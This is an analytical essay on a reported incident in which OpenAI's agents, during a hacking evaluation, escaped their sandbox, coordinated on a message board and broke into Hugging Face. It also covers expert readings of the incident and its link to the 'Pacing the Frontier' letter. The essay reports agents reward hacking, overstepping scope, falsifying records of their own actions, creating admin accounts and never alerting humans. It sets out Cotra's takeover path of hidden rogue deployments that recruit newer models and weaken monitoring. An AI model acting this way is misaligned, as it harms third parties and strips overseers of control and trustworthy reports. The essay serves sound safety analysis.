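In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the models had hacked Hugging Face "to steal the answers to a benchmark", and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* described them as searching for a solution to the test. Both articles were based on OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and little other information was available. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. Most people who signed the letter on 28 July could therefore have known only the answer-stealing explanation.

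The investigation found that within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way.

OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had generated. Hundreds of agents didn't know this and spent days looking for a way to make a cheat look legitimate. They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for the scorer's code, or for records of earlier runs that would show how the scorer worked.

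Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Agents could have more than one reason, and the model found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 wanted a solution to their task or the records of other agents' attempts. It classified the main reason as understanding or obtaining the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and as getting solutions or records for about 30%.

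OpenAI has not fully adopted this correction. In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI still writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and presents the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal the solutions.

The investigators' argument is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the AI model's count. An agent that can generate the flag has much less reason to steal it. Many of the agents also believed their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no proper solution to steal. OpenAI's own figures support the investigators. Of the tasks that came up on the message board, 93% were among the 22% that no model had solved. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

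So many agents looked for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible, but that does not fully explain why they helped one another. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. Others had almost nothing to gain from the break-in and joined because it might help the group. OpenAI suspects that the agents cooperated because it had trained its models to collaborate through an official channel, which taught them that working with other agents is useful.

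The agents generally knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. For example, when one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another told it not to, and it obeyed. But an automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and none in which it tried.

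The attack did not achieve its main purpose. OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives", which is true of breaking into servers. The investigators found no sign that the agents had learned how to fool the scorer by 13 July, and the agents seem to have learned little about it from searching Hugging Face.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI eventually gave the investigators unusually good access. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They suspected that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI checked and found that its selection covered only about 30% of that activity. The company then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

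Altogether they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the board. To test how complete the new collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the moment an agent wrote each one, which they found for 93. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

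OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it gave the investigators the computing they needed, worth about $400,000 at its usual prices. It had the right to remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit they worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

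A bigger weakness is that there was too much evidence for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive.

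The investigators checked what they could by hand, but could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They thought it tended to side with the agents whose transcripts it was reading. If so, the agents may have been more deceptive than the report suggests, and less impressive as a team. The broad totals are fairly reliable, because the investigators could check them against the message board. The count of motives is less reliable, and they say they had no time to inspect it carefully.

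The agents had also learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts contain such falsifications, though all those the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

The largest gap comes from the scope of the investigation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed that it would cover the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how the company handled the incident. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job.

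Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident about the days of the attack, for which they have OpenAI's account, the investigators' transcripts and Hugging Face's records. They have little besides OpenAI's word for the notes in May, the decision of 27 June and the discovery on 19 July, which reveal the most about how well the company was supervising its models. OpenAI's account of these events is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe, but nobody outside the company has established who decided that the June run could continue, or why.

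## Sandbox failure, cheating on a test, or loss of control

People who agree about what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face disagree about what kind of failure it was. Many security specialists blame the sandbox. OpenAI describes it as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, thinks it came close to a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

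| Reading | What went wrong | What to expect if it is right | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | Agents could reach the internet through a shared server | Agents keep probing, but a well-built sandbox stops them from doing harm outside it | Stronger isolation, better monitoring, staff who stop suspicious tests |
| Reward hacking | Impossible tasks and faulty training taught agents to cheat | Attacks become rarer as developers repair the tasks, and agents ignore anything that cannot help their score | Better tasks, and training that does not reward cheats |
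| Early loss of control | Agents cooperated with one another against their developers' wishes | Cooperation outlasts single tasks and spreads to newer models, which learn to hide from people | Limits on what a company's own agents may do until people can control them |

### A badly built sandbox

Two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Jake Williams, a security specialist at the advisory firm IANS, said that OpenAI had tested advanced models "without sufficient isolation", that the incident was a marketing ploy, or both (IANS, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Reveals About AI Agent Risk*, 2026).

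The theory that the hack was a marketing stunt now looks less plausible. Altman said that OpenAI paused training after the hack, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* pointed out that a company would be unlikely to invent an incident that made it do that. OpenAI also later admitted that its staff had let a suspicious test continue in June, which reflects badly on the company.

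Williams's point about isolation has held up much better. The security engineer Horatau (2026) developed it after the August reports in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, which calls it a classic design error to isolate agents and then give them a shared component with network access. Engineers have struggled with sandboxes for over 30 years. Browser developers now assume that something will eventually break out, so they add further barriers, and monitoring that limits the damage.

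A sandbox built to hold hackers ought to survive the failure of any single part, so it would be a weak excuse for OpenAI to say that nobody knew about the flaws its agents used to reach the internet. That excuse also doesn't cover the break-in to OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, when agents escaped a container through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. Containers share the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the machine they run on, as The Stack explains, so a flaw there can expose the whole machine. OpenAI has largely accepted Horatau's argument. It now runs research agents in small virtual machines instead of containers, and recommends several independent controls for each security goal.

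OpenAI's staff failed as well as its software. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed some signs that its models were breaking out and had failed to act on others.

A weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked another company. Some security specialists consider the second question less urgent. George Gerchow, a colleague of Williams, told IANS, "Govern what agents can reach before you worry about whether they mean to." This is good advice for a business that buys agents, but more awkward for the company that makes them, because using a sandbox designed for hostile code means treating its own product as hostile. Anyone who thinks that precaution is necessary already accepts much of the argument made by people who worry about control.

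### Training that rewarded cheating

The best evidence that this was reward hacking comes from OpenAI's training records. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It got into the place where the original was stored and copied it. In another, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time itself. Both agents received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

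OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the hack. Most of it was far milder than the hack, such as finding an answer on a public website. The company admits that it sometimes wants an agent to find a clever shortcut, so it is difficult to decide which shortcuts to punish.

During the ExploitGym test, OpenAI gave some agents much larger reasoning budgets than its customers can use. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. This is consistent with agents trying honest methods first and cheating when those run out, though a larger budget also gave them more time to find the board by chance.

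Several experts interpreted the hack this way in July. *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who said that the AI was set a goal and "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that any failure lay with the people who had designed the test, relaxed the controls and underestimated the models. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that this was not really "running amok".

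The August evidence makes Ó hÉigeartaigh's account hard to defend. The agents gave up on the assignment, which allowed only one way in, but kept pursuing the score. He also saw no sign that the agents had tried to mislead anyone, but Wijk and colleagues later found that at least 20% of the agents they studied had shown clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions.

OpenAI calls the hack an outlier, the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led other agents astray. "Rare" is questionable because agents had already encountered accidentally impossible tasks twice within a week in May. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable. If a training run had a million tasks and one in a thousand was broken, agents would still face a thousand impossible tasks.

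The agents' willingness to make sacrifices is a bigger problem for this reading. A leading agent appointed "recruiters", which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to agree.

OpenAI attributes the cooperation to having trained its agents to work together, and its records partly support this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing restricted data, rose sharply. Agents may also have mistaken other agents' requests for legitimate instructions. Both explanations are plausible but not very reassuring, because agents could keep helping each other even when it wouldn't raise their score.

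### Cotra's estimate

Of the three investigators, Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion. In a post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she wrote that the hack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", specifically one in which AI first takes over the company that built it.

This is not a 50% probability of a takeover. It is a rough judgement of how far the agents' behaviour had already moved towards one. Cotra considers four things: how many agents are involved, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their unwanted goals are, and how much they deceive. Her argument has three steps:

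1. Another jump of the same size in these respects could motivate agents to maintain a *rogue deployment*, in which they keep running inside the company in secret.
2. Capabilities are advancing so fast that the best agents will probably be able to set one up within six months. She wrote this in late August, so the period ends around the end of February 2027.
3. The hidden agents could then recruit newer and more capable models, try to make them loyal to the group, and weaken the company's security and monitoring. Each success would make the next one easier.

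Some of this is less speculative than it sounds, because by 19 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Material left behind by earlier agents had also helped a different model break in, apparently without anyone planning it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up hidden deployments or copied their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company, though he doubts that they did.

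Astral Codex Ten reprints a Reuters passage in which unnamed people say an agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. One of these people also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If agents disconnected them on purpose, that would be stronger evidence for Cotra's view than the hack, but the passage leaves open who or what did it.

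Cotra's argument is weakest on the agents' goals. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the one that handed out hundreds of assignments seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once others found no connection between its servers and the test programs. Running in secret for months would require a goal that outlasts the test, and developing one could be much more than half the distance to that outcome. One possible answer is that longer assignments would supply such a goal, since an agent given six months to improve a model would have a reason to keep itself running that long.

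Cotra also extrapolates beyond what the investigators examined. They had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or whether the hack was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI lost control only partially. For about 12 days it did not know what its agents were doing on the internet, so it could not direct or correct them. Once it knew, it could stop them. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down everything that ran on the research model's family, although it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Nolan describes a worse case, in which a model copies itself to other machines until nobody can find it or turn it off.

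### Testing the readings against the same facts

The agents knew that the attack was outside the scope of their task, which rules out an innocent misunderstanding. In July, David Spies had criticised ExploitGym for leaving unintended solutions in its tasks and disqualifying them afterwards. Astral Codex Ten, which quotes him, took this to mean that an agent had to guess which solution was allowed. The agents' reasoning shows that they did not have to guess, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped them. Their knowledge is consistent with both reward hacking and a loss of control. It makes little difference to the security argument, since a good sandbox should contain an agent regardless of what it knows.

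Almost none of the agents considered telling a person, and none tried. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it would be about 1 in 400. But the agents were not independent, since nearly all of them ran on the same two models and they read each other's messages. A company therefore cannot count on one honest agent in a large group to report an attack.

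If the agents had been trying to escape human control, however, we would expect them to have deceived the people in charge, not just stayed silent. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about altering their records wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. This is the best reason to prefer reward hacking to Cotra's reading as an explanation of what happened in July. It is less reassuring about the future, because the agents imagined that the scorer was checking their honesty for the developers, and agents that learn to fool such a scorer learn something that would also work on people.

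The models were running without production safeguards, which supports reading the incident as a sandbox failure or cheating on a test rather than a loss of control. OpenAI's later tests suggest that its ordinary product setup can make attacks on systems outside the task more than 100 times rarer. As a rough estimate, that would reduce the 700 attackers to fewer than seven, perhaps too few to form much of an organisation. OpenAI also found that its review model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. A model determined to escape its developers would presumably be harder to restrain, though a cleverer one might behave well only while it was being watched.

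Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, warned in July that people worried about misalignment might claim too much. He suspected that some of the models involved had received no training in good behaviour, in which case the hack could not show that such training fails. His warning still applies to the research model, which made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI has said little about how it was trained. It applies much less to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Sol's agents ran without their hacking filters, but they had not been trained to obey every request, and some joined the attack anyway. OpenAI may have launched fewer Sol agents, so their small share of the attackers doesn't show that Sol was better behaved.

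The three explanations of the hack are mostly compatible. Faulty training and impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for a way to cheat. The shared server let them find one another and reach the internet, and by cooperating they got much further than most could have alone. OpenAI could probably have prevented the break-in by fixing any one of these problems. The main disagreement is about which problem will be hardest to fix in more capable models.

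### Whether it was only OpenAI

Some commentators thought OpenAI had a particular problem. Fiora Starlight, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, accused the company of training for raw capability at the expense of its models' values. She suspected that Anthropic had produced no comparable warning because it paid more attention to values.

Anthropic's disclosure weakens that contrast. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether any of its models had escaped unnoticed. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed-off environments and hacked three organisations, in some cases as early as April. One model planted malicious code in a software repository and tried to access money it had no permission to use. The damage appears to have been limited, and the Center for AI Safety mentions no cooperation like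 that among OpenAI's agents. But Anthropic was slower to notice the problem, taking about three months to detect the earliest cases, while OpenAI took less than two weeks.

Xbow, a company whose agents test clients' security with their permission, reported a similar case from its laboratory. The company had forgotten to switch on its safeguards, and an agent broke into a system, stole login credentials and used them to explore the target's internal messaging and cloud accounts, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. As at OpenAI, the agent was doing a hacking exercise without its usual restraints, so both cases are poor evidence about how agents behave in ordinary office work.

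An earlier escape at Anthropic is even weaker evidence. In April the company disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had broken out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher, but Anthropic had told the model to try to break out.

The UK AI Security Institute has the best comparison between companies, because it gave their models the same kind of test. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the hack, the institute reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. It counted any action that was prohibited or outside the scope of the task as an attempt to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, models often failed to admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

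OpenAI's model behaved worse than the others, but in a similar way. These percentages include minor cheating as well as serious attacks, so we cannot use them to estimate the chance of another attack like the one on Hugging Face. They do suggest that the motive behind the hack is common. According to Nolan, Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure its abilities.

The institute, a government body, had its own serious incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests. OpenAI didn't run the test or train the model, so its sandbox and training methods can't explain what happened.

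Anthropic's Ethan Perez wrote in a post quoted by Platformer that "no lab has a robust solution" and that his company should act as if the hack had happened to it. Independent testers are also getting less time to find such problems. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that testers used to have about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes have five days.

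Cheating is therefore common across companies, and OpenAI is not the only one with weak containment. There is much less evidence of hundreds of agents cooperating. OpenAI calls its own case the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting without authorisation, so Cotra's reading depends heavily on one episode and one experimental model. But Anthropic found its escapes only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search, so a company that has reported none may not have searched.

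## How signatories and the press connected the hack to the letter

Most news reports on *Pacing the Frontier* mentioned the Hugging Face hack. Some noted only that the letter came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Others wrote that the hack had prompted the letter, a much stronger claim that needs different evidence.

### Four possible links

A writer who mentions the hack and the letter together could be making any of four claims.

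| Link | Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The letter came out soon after the hack became public | The dates |
| Cause | People wrote or signed the letter because of the hack | When the drafting began, and what moved people to sign |
| Illustration | The hack is an example of the risk the signatories mean | How closely the hack resembles that risk |
| Inference | A company that cannot control its agents now takes a greater risk if it lets them automate AI research | Whether the weakness would last as AI took over the research |

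OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and the letter appeared on 28 July, which settles the timing. The other three claims can be true or false independently. Suppose a town petitions for a fire station a week after a warehouse burns down. If the organisers wrote the petition in the spring, the fire did not cause the petition, but the fire could still be a good example of what they feared. The fire could also have frightened people into signing, even if it started in a way that no fire station could have dealt with.

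### How the press made the connection

Several of the first reports linked the letter to the hack only by timing. CNN's wire story placed the letter "on the heels of major advancements and burgeoning threats" and gave the hack as its example. AFP's headline, *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare*, made the same connection. Many readers probably took "after" to mean "because of", though AFP did not write that.

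*The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (Dom, 2026), published by Euronews on 29 July, describes the call as coming "in response to a recent security scare". It cites no signatory or organiser for this claim.

Fortune's claims about the link between the hack and the letter grew stronger over time. In July, Nolan put the letter "in the wake of" the hack and added that the incident "appears to have sparked widespread alarm inside and outside the labs". That claim is hedged and concerns people's mood more than the letter's origin. By 2 September, Nolan (2026) had dropped the hedge, writing in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that "the wave of rogue AI incidents prompted" the letter. The information released in those five weeks, including OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigation, concerned the agents' behaviour,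 and Nolan gives no new evidence about how the letter began.

Another problem is that part of the "wave" probably came too late to prompt the letter. Nolan's September article is mainly about Anthropic, which had paused some training after two incidents that came to light in late July. On 29 July, the day after the letter, Mowshowitz was still urging Anthropic to check whether it had problems like OpenAI's.

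Nolan also reports that some people in the industry thought the letter had caused the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Roon, an OpenAI employee who signed under that pseudonym, asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". This is doubtful for OpenAI, because Axios had already reported in July that, according to Altman, the hack had forced the company to pause its training.

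Axios' own account of causes is the most plausible in the early coverage. It traces the growing demand for government intervention to three disclosures. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a coordinated means of pausing, and on 21 July, OpenAI admitted the hack. Axios was explaining a broad change of opinion, of which the letter was one result, and two of the three causes would remain if the hack had never happened.

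The Next Web used the hack to illustrate the signatories' fear of recursive self-improvement, writing that this worry "stopped being abstract days earlier", when OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face. The example doesn't fit, because OpenAI's agents were not building a successor or speeding up AI research. The hack is a much better example of the signatories' next concern, that people might become unable to "understand or control the resulting systems".

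The Decoder based its illustration on Dawn Song's mention of ExploitGym. Her mention shows that she, like OpenAI, considered the benchmark a useful measure of hacking ability, but it doesn't show that she had the hack in mind.

### When the organisers began

The claim that the hack caused the letter depends on when the organisers started work, which they do not seem to have published. The website shows only "July 2026". The Next Web credits Bloomberg with first reporting that the letter was circulating, but doesn't mention how long it had been circulating.

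OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and told the public the next day. If the letter was a reaction to the hack, its writers then had a week to draft it, agree on the text with people at several competing companies, build a website and collect signatures.

The letter came only a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, but a response in that time was possible. Congressman Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, according to *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), a hostile account of the letter in the student newspaper the Stanford Review. He may have had a draft ready. His press release responded openly to the hack, calling the danger "no longer theoretical" and naming GPT-5.6 Sol and Hugging Face. The signatories of the letter five days later named neither.

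The letter's silence about the hack would be stronger evidence that the two were unrelated if OpenAI had played no part in the wording. Altman told reporters on 29 July that his company had helped to shape the letter. OpenAI was still explaining the hack to the public, so it had an interest in keeping the subject out of a joint statement. Nobody has shown that it asked for the hack to be left out, and in the remarks Axios reports, Altman did not say when OpenAI became involved or which phrases it influenced. Still, we would expect the letter not to mention the hack if the two were unrelated, and also if OpenAI found the subject embarrassing.

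Soares, who had no part in the drafting, was sure that "everyone's communications teams fought hard over the particular wording". If several companies did negotiate over the letter's seven sentences, drafting is less likely to have begun after 21 July.

The signature count also suggests that the organisers started recruiting before publication. The list had 1,134 names on the first day and grew by only 190 over the next five days, despite worldwide news coverage. Colleagues sharing the link that morning could explain some of the first-day total. However, Roon mentioned signing under a real name before the organisers decided that the pseudonym would be "cooler", so they were evidently editing the list by hand. Mowshowitz thought that they had concentrated on senior people. None of this shows whether the recruiting began before 21 July or in the week after it.

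The ideas in the letter are older than the hack. Anthropic had published most of the argument on 4 June. On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed an essay recommending an international deal to avoid a race to superintelligence, with a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet on 8 July, but they had not yet broken into Hugging Face, and nobody outside the company knew about them.

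Wang argues that the letter was part of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. He also calls it the first mass advocacy "orchestrated in the aftermath" of the hack. These claims are in tension, because if the campaign was premeditated, the hack was an opportunity for the organisers and not their reason for starting. Wang's evidence is mostly the past jobs, donations and funders of the people behind Guidelight and Encode AI, the two nonprofits that helped. Those connections don't establish when the organisers began writing the letter.

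The organisers probably started work on the letter before 21 July, given how much work it took and how old its ideas were. If so, the hack did not prompt the letter, though it may have sped up publication or persuaded more people to sign. A dated draft or an early invitation to sign would settle when the work began.

### Whether most signatories cited the hack

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes computer security guidance, claims that most signatories cite the hack as the trigger for the letter. The comments in the first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* contradict this, since only one of the 70, Walker Smith's, mentions the hack.

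Even a more generous count does not support the claim. Thirteen comments mention keeping or losing control of AI, and five mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the hack inspired all of these and no comment belongs to both groups, they would still make up only 18 of 70 comments, or about a quarter. The other 1,064 people on the list left no comment, so the site does not show what most signatories would cite.

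The Alliance might have meant statements made elsewhere, but those Mowshowitz collected don't support its claim either. He reprinted remarks by eight signatories, four of whom had also commented on the site, and only one of the eight alluded to the hack. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether anyone would ever need to slow AI down, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish that big training improvements were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wanted the option of changing pace because AI is moving fast and coordination takes preparation.

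The official endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention the hack either. OpenAI had good reason to avoid the subject. Anthropic, as its rival, had less reason to, although it may have suspected it would soon have incidents of its own to report.

### What people said in July

Vie McCoy of OpenAI was the signatory who alluded to the hack, writing that "recent events" had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had thought. McCoy almost certainly meant the hack, though OpenAI had disclosed another sandbox escape the day before. McCoy treated the hack as a reason to worry about alignment but did not call it the reason for signing, and praised the letter for asking the government to do something the companies could not do on their own. McCoy also opposed stopping AI development and promised to fight any permanent pause.

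Altman did not sign, as Dom and AFP both reported, but he linked the hack to pacing more directly. In the podcast interview released the same day as the letter, he called the hack the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said he was "a little surprised" that more people did not feel the same. A few days earlier, on another podcast, he had said the singularity had arrived and that he meant to counter "terrifying" visions of AI's future.

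He wanted pacing to give society time to harden itself against what the new models can do. This is close to the letter's third premise, about buying time for security, but it is not the letter's main reason for pacing. The next day, on Capitol Hill, he said that AI might need pacing "as the models get more capable". Neither remark depends on AI doing AI research, because a bank that needs six months to repair its software needs that time whether people or agents designed the model that attacks it.

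Before the hack, Mowshowitz would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the available methods were poor and it was too early, but he already wanted governments to prepare. Afterward, he thought preparation had become more urgent and that OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix severe misalignment. He thought the letter's request was right either way. Someone with his views would have signed a month earlier, so the hack can explain why they felt more urgency but not why they signed.

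People outside the companies were the first to treat the hack as a reason to fear automated AI research. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Peter Wildeford took "last week's incident" as a sign that "we don't have full control over our AI systems". He then warned that companies building towards recursive self-improvement might rapidly lose the ability to control what they make.

### Krueger's bridge

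David Krueger most clearly connected the two dangers. He told Nolan that misalignment and recursive self-improvement "kind of go hand in hand", and that it would be "insane" to pursue self-improvement and "fully hand over the controls" to a system that is not clearly aligned. His argument depends on whether the system is clearly aligned, and the hack is evidence about whether present systems are.

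The combination could be worse than either danger alone. Suppose a company lets an agent write the training tasks for its next model, along with the tests that measure the result. An agent that puts a good score ahead of a good model has an incentive to write easy tests. The next model then looks better than it is, and it may have learned from the faulty tasks to put scores first too. If that model writes the tasks for its successor, each generation can hide the faults of the one before.

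OpenAI's agents spent days trying to find out how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Agents doing AI research would often write the scorer themselves. This is the best reason to think the hack is relevant to automated research, even though the agents were taking a hacking test.

The weak point in Krueger's argument is the word "fully". In July, people at the companies still chose the research questions and could throw out a bad test, and OpenAI wants even its planned automated researcher to work under human supervision. The argument applies in full only once people have stopped checking, but it applies in part whenever they check too little. OpenAI's staff had let a suspicious run continue on 27 June, while people still directed the research.

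Nolan presents the interaction between these two risks as one of the signatories' central concerns, but the public comments hardly support this. Krueger did not sign the letter as an employee of one of the companies, and Nolan quotes no signatory making this argument. The interaction is a good reason to sign, but in July mostly other people offered it on the signatories' behalf.

### What "emerging risks" covers

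The letter's wording made it easy to interpret as referring to the hack. Soares had complained that "emerging risks" could mean either present incidents or human extinction. A reader thinking of escaped models would see the hack as what the signatories want time to deal with, while a signatory thinking of extinction would see it as at most an early and mild example.

Soares's complaint matters because the two meanings call for different remedies. A company can address sandbox escapes with better sandboxes. Soares thinks security measures would be futile against a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and that mentioning them misleads readers into thinking ordinary methods can solve the problem. In his view, reporters who explain the letter through the hack make the danger look too manageable. Mowshowitz was less cynical and thought security measures were necessary but insufficient.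 He thought people could argue about what else was needed once they had agreed to start.

The evidence from August makes the two meanings harder to separate than Soares suggested. He says the greater danger begins with AI systems that learn to hide their tracks and replicate. OpenAI's agents made small falsifications in their own records, which is the same kind of behaviour, though far less serious than what Soares fears. The phrase still hides a real disagreement about how far such behaviour will go, and Soares is right that a reader could not discover it from the letter.

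### After the August reports

Signatories spoke much more openly about the hack after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on 26 August. The clearest example is Ethan Perez of Anthropic, who commented in July on the constant sprint to prevent new risks without mentioning the hack. In the 31 August post quoted by Platformer, he wrote that no company had a robust solution and that he and many colleagues were excited about pacing "for this reason".

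Perez, a signatory, wanted time to "fully solve issues like these" before companies built much more capable systems. He was inferring from the hack that the next models could be dangerous. He doesn't say here who or what would build those systems, so his argument would hold even if people did all the research. His July comment might have reflected the same worry, or the August findings might have changed his priorities.

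Jack Clark, his colleague and another signatory, explained the same day why he considered the attack a wake-up call. He said the agents had cooperated as a swarm, changed their goals together and sacrificed themselves for the group, all of which people find very hard. He worried that AI systems are better at coordinating than humans and "much, much faster moving than us". Clark does not mention the letter in the passage Platformer quotes. Platformer makes the connection by presenting him as one of the signatories who had noticed that the warning was coming true. Clark had already proposed a coordinated brake on 4 June, so the hack cannot have given him the idea.

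Platformer made the boldest claim, that AI capabilities have "already advanced beyond our ability to understand and control them", echoing the letter's second premise. But the signatories warned about what might happen if AI research accelerated, a condition Platformer left out. The episode is good evidence that a company can lose track of its agents for days. It is weaker evidence that people have already lost the ability to control AI, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it knew what they were doing.

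Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the post "An Alien Mind" on 6 September. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also said that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who appreciates the stakes.

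Pachocki argues from weak control now to danger if development continues at full speed, and the inference from the hack takes the same form. But Axios, not Pachocki, brought up the hack, adding that "those fears turned concrete last month". (The break-in was in July; the detailed reports came out in August.) The failure at his own company presumably influenced his judgement about monitoring, though someone who had reached the same view through years of alignment research could also have said what Axios quotes.

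In September, other insiders were more concerned about where AI was heading than about the Hugging Face hack. Ball wrote of "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks, and thought a loss of control was possible. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter while at Anthropic, left the company and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His accusation concerns the letter's original subject and doesn't depend on the hack.

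### Amodei's two concerns

In his September essay, Dario Amodei gave the hack as one of two things that had convinced him, over the previous few months, that companies must improve AI more slowly. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He linked to Pachocki's post as evidence that this was happening across the industry.

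Amodei anticipated two arguments for dismissing the hack. The first was that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He replied that a group of agents with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. The second was that the hack was one company's failure. He replied that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

His forecast combines the two concerns. He worried that, because capabilities are advancing faster and faster, such a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027, counting from the essay) using a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered no calculation to support this. The forecast also assumes that misalignment stays about as bad while capabilities grow, but OpenAI was already changing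 the training and monitoring that had contributed to the hack.

Amodei and Krueger connect self-improvement to misalignment in different ways. Krueger fears giving misaligned AI control over research. Amodei's argument depends only on automated research making the next models arrive sooner, before anyone has fixed what went wrong with the last ones. It would hold even if the agents did their research honestly and people checked every result, as long as the checking did not slow the research much.

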